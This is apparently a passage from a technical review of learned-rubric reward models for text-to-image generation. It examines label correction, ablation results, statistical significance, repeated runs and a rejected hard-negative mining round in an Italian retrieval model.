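These methods all rely on the model's own margins, so they can reverse correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet. Cho and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with ordinary DPO and correcting labels only later. They also measure each margin relative to the average, so a correctly ranked pair can count as evidence against its own label. For example, if the average is +1 and the standard deviation is 1, a margin of +0.2 becomes a relative margin of −0.8. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead reduces the weight of pairs whose margins are sensitive to small changes to the model. In its tests, reversed labels were more common among those pairs.

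Automatic correction is most dangerous for minority preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer photographic images, 20% prefer plainer illustrations, and each pair has one label. A reward that fits this population gives the photographic image a margin of log 4, or about 1.4. The minority's labels all look like errors, and improving a shared reward won't change that. If a filter drops half of these labels, the majority appears to be 89% and the fitted margin grows to 2.1, which overstates how much people agree.

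A majority vote doesn't solve this. If five new people judge a pair labelled by someone in the minority, the majority will favour the other image 94% of the time. Reversing the label would record a real preference as a mistake. Keeping the proportion of votes avoids that. Recording who gave each label does too, because errors caused by a minority taste should be in the same direction and often come from the same people, whereas random mistakes should be scattered across annotators and subjects.

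The published cap is gentler than these filters if it works as the algorithm suggests. An excluded pair can't go to Gemini again, but it seems to stay among the 256 pairs that determine the weights. A minority preference therefore still influences the reward, although nobody writes another rubric to explain it. Keeping excluded pairs in the regression also shows whether a rubric written for another pair has corrected their ranking.

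A developer can combine these options. After two failed diagnoses of a pair, the developer sends it to three new annotators. If all three reject the original label, the developer corrects it, unless there are signs that it reflects a minority taste. If they split, their votes replace the single label and the diagnosis stops. If they confirm the label, Gemini scores both images on the rubrics already written for the pair. If Gemini's scores for the two images differ clearly but the judge's don't, the pair should wait for a stronger judge. Otherwise it returns to the pool, behind errors that the loop hasn't tried. Twenty persistent pairs would need only 60 new labels.

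## Testing whether the mining and the schedule helped

The main evidence that mined pairs improve a rubric reward is an ablation in which Kao and colleagues add the parts of their method one at a time. It compares mined pairs with random ones, but the gains are small and hard to tell from noise. The ablation doesn't test the error types, the changing ratios or the selection cap.

### The ablation

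The starting point is AutoRule, an earlier method that prompts a language model to explain why people preferred an output, turns the explanations into rules and gives every rule the same weight. Each row adds one part to the row above, and the 8-billion-parameter judge does all the scoring.

| Data used to learn rubrics | Version | MMRB2 | HPSv3 test | PickScore test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | AutoRule | 59.1% | 62.8% | 61.1% |
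| HPSv3 | + fitted weights, negative ones allowed | 59.2% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| HPSv3 | + positive weights only | 60.1% | 63.4% | 62.2% |
| HPSv3 | + several rounds with random pairs | 60.3% | 63.1% | 61.6% |
| HPSv3 | + mined pairs instead of random ones | 61.3% | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| HPSv3 | + clustering to choose the 256 pairs | 62.5% | 63.9% | 61.7% |
| PickScore | AutoRule | 56.4% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
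| PickScore | + fitted weights, negative ones allowed | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.9% |
| PickScore | + positive weights only | 58.2% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| PickScore | + several rounds with random pairs | 59.4% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| PickScore | + mined pairs instead of random ones | 61.0% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| PickScore | + clustering to choose the 256 pairs | 62.4% | 61.5% | 63.2% |

Mining raised accuracy on MMRB2 by 1.0 point with HPSv3 data and by 1.6 points with PickScore data, in each case a little over a quarter of the total improvement over AutoRule. With HPSv3 data, however, the whole refinement loop added almost no accuracy on the HPSv3 test set. A single fit with positive weights ranked 63.4% of those pairs correctly, and several rounds with mined pairs raised this to 63.5%.

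*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a sensible benchmark for testing whether hard pairs help. The team had nine models judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if at least 90% of the judgments agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair, and the team removed pairs with large disagreements or average ratings near the middle of the scale. Annotators agreed on 95.3% of the remaining image pairs, so these pairs are hard for models, but the two responses are mostly not close in quality.

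The random version may have been at a disadvantage. If the reward misranks 36% of the training pairs, a random draw of 16 contains about six errors and ten correctly ranked pairs. If that version used the same diagnosis prompt, Gemini had to explain ranking failures for the ten pairs that were ranked correctly. A fairer baseline would use a prompt that asks why people preferred the image and doesn't mention a failure.

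The ablation also tests mining before adding clustering, so it doesn't show how much mining adds to the finished method. An appendix reports that clustering raises MMRB2 accuracy from 60.3% to 62.4% on HPSv3 data, while the ablation shows a rise from 61.3% to 62.5%. Since 60.3% is the score with random pairs, the appendix's figure for clustering may include the gain from mining.

Even a large gain here would only show that the selector as a whole beats choosing pairs at random. Sampling failures uniformly might work just as well, and neither Sun and colleagues' ablation of low-margin pairs nor the MARS experiments rule this out.

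### Sampling error on the test sets

If a reward model ranks a share p of n test pairs correctly, its accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 1.5 points on MMRB2's 1,000 pairs, 0.43 on the 12,864 PickScore pairs and 0.26 on the 34,344 HPSv3 pairs. The difference between two accuracies from separate samples has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.2 points on MMRB2. Both MMRB2 gains are smaller than that.

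A paired test is sharper because both versions rank the same pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each test item, so that items both versions find easy or both find hard cancel out. Only the pairs that one version ranks correctly and the other doesn't affect the result. If these make up a share d of the test set and the accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference is

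√((d − Δ²) / n).

Kao and colleagues don't report d, but Sun and colleagues give a measured example. Their learned rubrics and the human-written ones were almost equally accurate on RubricBench, yet only one of the two was right on 26.8% of the pairs. If the same share applied to MMRB2, a one-point gain would mean that the mined version was right on 139 of the 268 disagreements and wrong on 129. Flipping a fair coin 268 times would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. For the 1.6-point gain, the split would be 142 to 126, and the coin flips would be at least that uneven about a third of the time.

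This comparison is known as McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides it in a free software library that takes a table of results for each test item. The MMRB2 gains would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two versions disagreed on no more than about 2.6% of the pairs with HPSv3 data, or 6.7% with PickScore data. Such low disagreement seems unlikely, since the two versions write different rubrics from the first round onward.

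The larger test sets give a clearer answer, at least for PickScore data. The standard errors below again assume disagreement on 26.8% of the pairs:

| Test set | Standard error of the paired difference | Gain from mining, HPSv3 data | Gain from mining, PickScore data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| PickScore | 0.46 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| HPSv3 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The gains of 1.3 and 1.5 points are about three and five standard errors, so they probably aren't due to chance in which test pairs were chosen. This assumes that the pairs are independent. If many share a prompt, the true standard errors are larger. Miller found that accounting for related questions can triple them, which would put even the 1.5-point gain below two standard errors.

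### How many test pairs a one-point gain needs

Miller also gives a formula for choosing the size of a test. For paired results that are simply right or wrong, and a small true gain δ, it comes to approximately

n = 7.85 d / δ².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of one point, δ is 0.01:

| Share of pairs on which the versions disagree | Test pairs needed |
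|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 15% | 11,800 |
| 26.8% | 21,000 |
| 48%, if their errors are unrelated | 37,300 |

At 26.8%, MMRB2 is about 20 times too small, and a gain would have to reach 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The HPSv3 test set is large enough, but scoring 21,000 pairs on 20 rubrics takes 840,000 judge calls, more than four times as many as scoring the training pairs for the whole refinement run.

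Small gaps between models can be statistically insignificant even on a large test. Chandrahas reanalysed nine language models' scores on a test of 14,042 questions. Gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between neighbouring models weren't significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Only total scores were public, so the reanalysis couldn't use a paired test. Anyone who publishes an ablation can easily make a paired test possible by releasing the result for each test pair.

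### Variation between runs

Kao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the reported results measure only the rubrics that one run produced, however large the test set is. Another run would select different pairs, and Gemini would write different rules. A set of rubrics that is better by chance can score higher on all three test sets at once, so the six gains in the ablation amount to only two comparisons.

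Work on training language models suggests that variation between training runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model with the same recipe and different random seeds produced variation roughly twice as large as the error usually quoted. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 5 points between reinforcement learning runs. With that standard deviation, it takes 16 runs of each version to confirm a 5-point gain, 44 to confirm a 3-point gain, and about 99 to confirm a 2-point gain.

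A rubric loop may vary less, because it doesn't train a network. But even if the standard deviation were only 1 point, confirming a 1-point gain would take 16 runs of each version.

Repeating a run with only a new random seed may understate how much the results vary. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) separates the sources of variation in reinforcement learning for computer-using agents. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, while most of it was due to the draw of training data or was unexplained. For a rubric loop, a repeat should therefore start from a new draw of 256 pairs.

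### The headline results

The finished reward, an 8-billion-parameter judge with rubrics learned from HPSv3 data, ranks 62.5% of the MMRB2 pairs correctly. The judge scores 59.4% when it compares the two images directly, the same as the trained HPSv3 reward model. Without rubrics, it scores 58.0% when it rates the images one at a time and ties count as half, so the rubrics add about 4.5 points. *VIEScore2* (2026) reports 56.6% for the same judge with a different scoring method and 61.4% for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra.

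Learned rubrics help a stronger judge less. Gemini-3-Flash scores 70.8% when it compares the images directly and 71.4% with the rubrics. On the HPSv3 test set, the trained HPSv3 reward model still beats the 8-billion-parameter judge with rubrics, 74.0% to 63.9%.

Kao and colleagues also used the rewards to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They tested it on two benchmarks of how well images follow their prompts, each with short and long prompts:

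| Benchmark | Preference data | Original generator | Trained reward model | AutoRule | AutoRubric-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF, short | HPSv3 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 |
| TIIF, long | HPSv3 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
| UniGenBench++, short | HPSv3 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| UniGenBench++, long | HPSv3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| TIIF, short | PickScore | 65.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
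| TIIF, long | PickScore | 62.7 | 66.1 | 65.3 | 69.0 |
| UniGenBench++, short | PickScore | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| UniGenBench++, long | PickScore | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 67.7 |

AutoRubric-T2I gives the best result in every row and beats AutoRule by 0.4 to 3.7 points. In a separate study, 30 graduate students each chose the best of four images for 20 prompts, with one image from each kind of generator in the table. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

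The published 95% interval for that share, 40.7% to 48.9%, was calculated as if the 600 votes were independent, but they cover only 20 prompts. If the true share varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would be roughly 35% to 54%. The result would still be well above chance.

None of these results can be credited to the selector, because AutoRubric-T2I differs from AutoRule in its fitted weights, positive-only rule, repeated rounds and clustering as well as its mined pairs. Nobody trained a generator on rubrics from random pairs or uniformly sampled failures, as would be needed to measure the selector's share of the improvement.

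### A comparison that would settle it

Four ways of choosing the pairs would separate the parts of the selector:

| Pairs selected in each round | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, with a neutral prompt | A single fit without refinement | Repeated rounds |
| Failures sampled uniformly | Random pairs | Mining |
| Failures sampled by type, fixed ratios | Failures sampled uniformly | Error types |
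| Failures sampled by type, changing ratios | The same types with fixed ratios | The schedule |

Each version should run with and without the cap. The cap makes almost no difference for random pairs, because nine draws of 16 pairs from 256 select each pair only 0.56 times on average. That leaves seven versions to run. The published cap rarely takes effect in the other versions either, so a test with a cap of two selections would be more informative.

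The fixed ratios should match the average of the changing ones, so that both versions have the same expected mixture over a full run and differ only in order. With rounds numbered from 0, the published schedule averages 0.53 small-margin, 0.33 large-margin and 0.13 high-reward errors.

With equal budgets, each version gets the same number of rounds, selected pairs and Gemini calls. Each regression should also include the same number of new rubrics. Otherwise, a version whose diagnoses happen to produce more rubrics gets more chances to find a useful one.

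For each repeat, all seven versions should start from the same new draw of 256 pairs and the same initial rubrics, and rank the same test pairs. The developer then compares versions within each repeat, which removes much of the variation due to the data. Suppose the true difference between two versions varies by 1 point from one repeat to the next. With 1,600 test pairs per repeat, the test adds an error of about 1.3 points, and detecting an average gain of one point takes

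7.85 × (1² + 1.3²) ≈ 21 repeats.

These could use 33,600 different pairs, nearly the whole HPSv3 test set. Repeating each of the seven versions 21 times takes 147 runs, or roughly 16 to 31 days on one machine with four A6000 graphics cards. Correcting for testing several parts at once would require up to about 40% more repeats.

A developer with less time could run just one comparison, between uniformly sampled failures and the full selector. This would take four to nine days. If the full selector does no better, there is little reason to use the more complicated version.

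### Warning signs during a run

Most developers will never run an experiment of that size, but the loop's own records can reveal many failures early:

| Warning sign | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| Training errors fall but validation accuracy doesn't rise | Both figures, recorded after every fit |
| One error type is empty | The number of eligible errors of each type, before sampling |
| New rubrics contradict old ones | Score differences for each pair of weighted rubrics |
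| Correctly ranked pairs become errors | Results for individual validation pairs, compared with the previous round |

If training errors fall while validation accuracy stays flat, the new rubrics probably explain only individual training pairs. Sun and colleagues check for this by comparing average margins on training and development pairs, and they stopped after three rounds because the gap had nearly closed. A gap can also close because the training pairs have become harder, so the development margin should be checked separately. In their run, it rose from about 0.28 to 0.39. The third round added only seven near-misses to the 847 already found, which suggests that a fourth would have found few more.

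If an error type is empty from the first round, the selector usually has a mistake, such as checking for small and large margins before high rewards. If the type empties later, the rubrics may have fixed those errors, or the cap may have excluded the ones that remain. Counting the errors before and after the cap distinguishes the two.

Two of the published PickScore rubrics for the smaller judge contradict each other and have nearly equal weights. One, weighted 0.57, puts a location's architecture and atmosphere ahead of the requested materials. The other, weighted 0.56, forbids replacing a requested material with a generic one. A developer can check whether such rubrics conflict in practice by correlating their score differences across the training pairs. A strong negative correlation means that they usually favour different images. If the correlation is positive, the conflict is mostly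 in the wording.

Total accuracy can rise even when many pairs that were already correct become errors. Suppose it rises by one point on 1,000 validation pairs. If the new rubrics corrected ten errors and changed nothing else, they are a clear improvement. If they corrected 60 errors and introduced 50, the net gain of ten pairs is smaller than its standard error of about 10.5. Reading some of the 50 new errors may also show which new rubric caused them.

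### ItColBERT's rejected round

Nello (2026), in *ItColBERT*, describes a mining round that looked reasonable but failed. ItColBERT is a model for searching Italian documents, trained on queries with relevant and irrelevant passages. For a second round of training, Nello had the first model search 200,000 passages for each of 50,000 queries, and took eight highly ranked passages per query as examples of irrelevant results. Nello skipped the top five results because many of those are relevant but unlabelled. This added about 186,000 examples to the original 2.5 million.

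The main target was MLDR-it, a test with long documents unlike the training data. All scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing relevant documents nearer the top:

| Test set | First round | With mined examples | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDR-it | 0.4008 | 0.3779 | −0.0229 | 0.082 |
| mMARCO-it | 0.7196 | 0.7297 | +0.0100 | below 0.0001 |
| MIRACL-ita | 0.7194 | 0.7091 | −0.0103 | 0.026 |
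| SQuAD-ita | 0.9026 | 0.8987 | −0.0039 | 0.011 |

The mined queries and passages all came from mMARCO, a translated collection of web searches that the model already handled well. The extra training improved results only on that kind of search. Having set the conditions for accepting the round in advance, Nello rejected it and released the first model.

If the validation set had come only from mMARCO, its results would have strongly supported accepting the second round. The published rubric loop has the same weakness, because its validation pairs come from the same dataset as its training pairs. A developer should keep a second validation set from another source and record which subjects the mined pairs cover.

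The two significant losses are weaker evidence of harm than their p-values suggest, because Nello trained each version only once. The p-values account for the choice of queries but not for variation between runs. The lack of improvement in the target score was still enough reason to reject the round, without proof of harm.

Choosing a version by its training objective would also have picked one with worse search quality. In an earlier stage, ItColBERT learned to copy another model's relevance scores. Its error on held-out examples fell steadily from 1.119 to 1.075, while a combined measure of search quality fell from 0.689 to 0.585. Nello therefore chose the version by search quality on half of the test queries and kept the other half to check the choice.

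Mining couldn't fix the poor MLDR-it results because the model processed only the first 512 tokens of each document. Every test document was longer than that, so the model covered only about 20% of the text. Splitting the documents into chunks and searching those raised the score from 0.401 to 0.461 without retraining. A rubric loop faces a similar limit when its judge can't detect the difference that people noticed. Examining a few dozen errors by hand before mining is an easy way to check for this.
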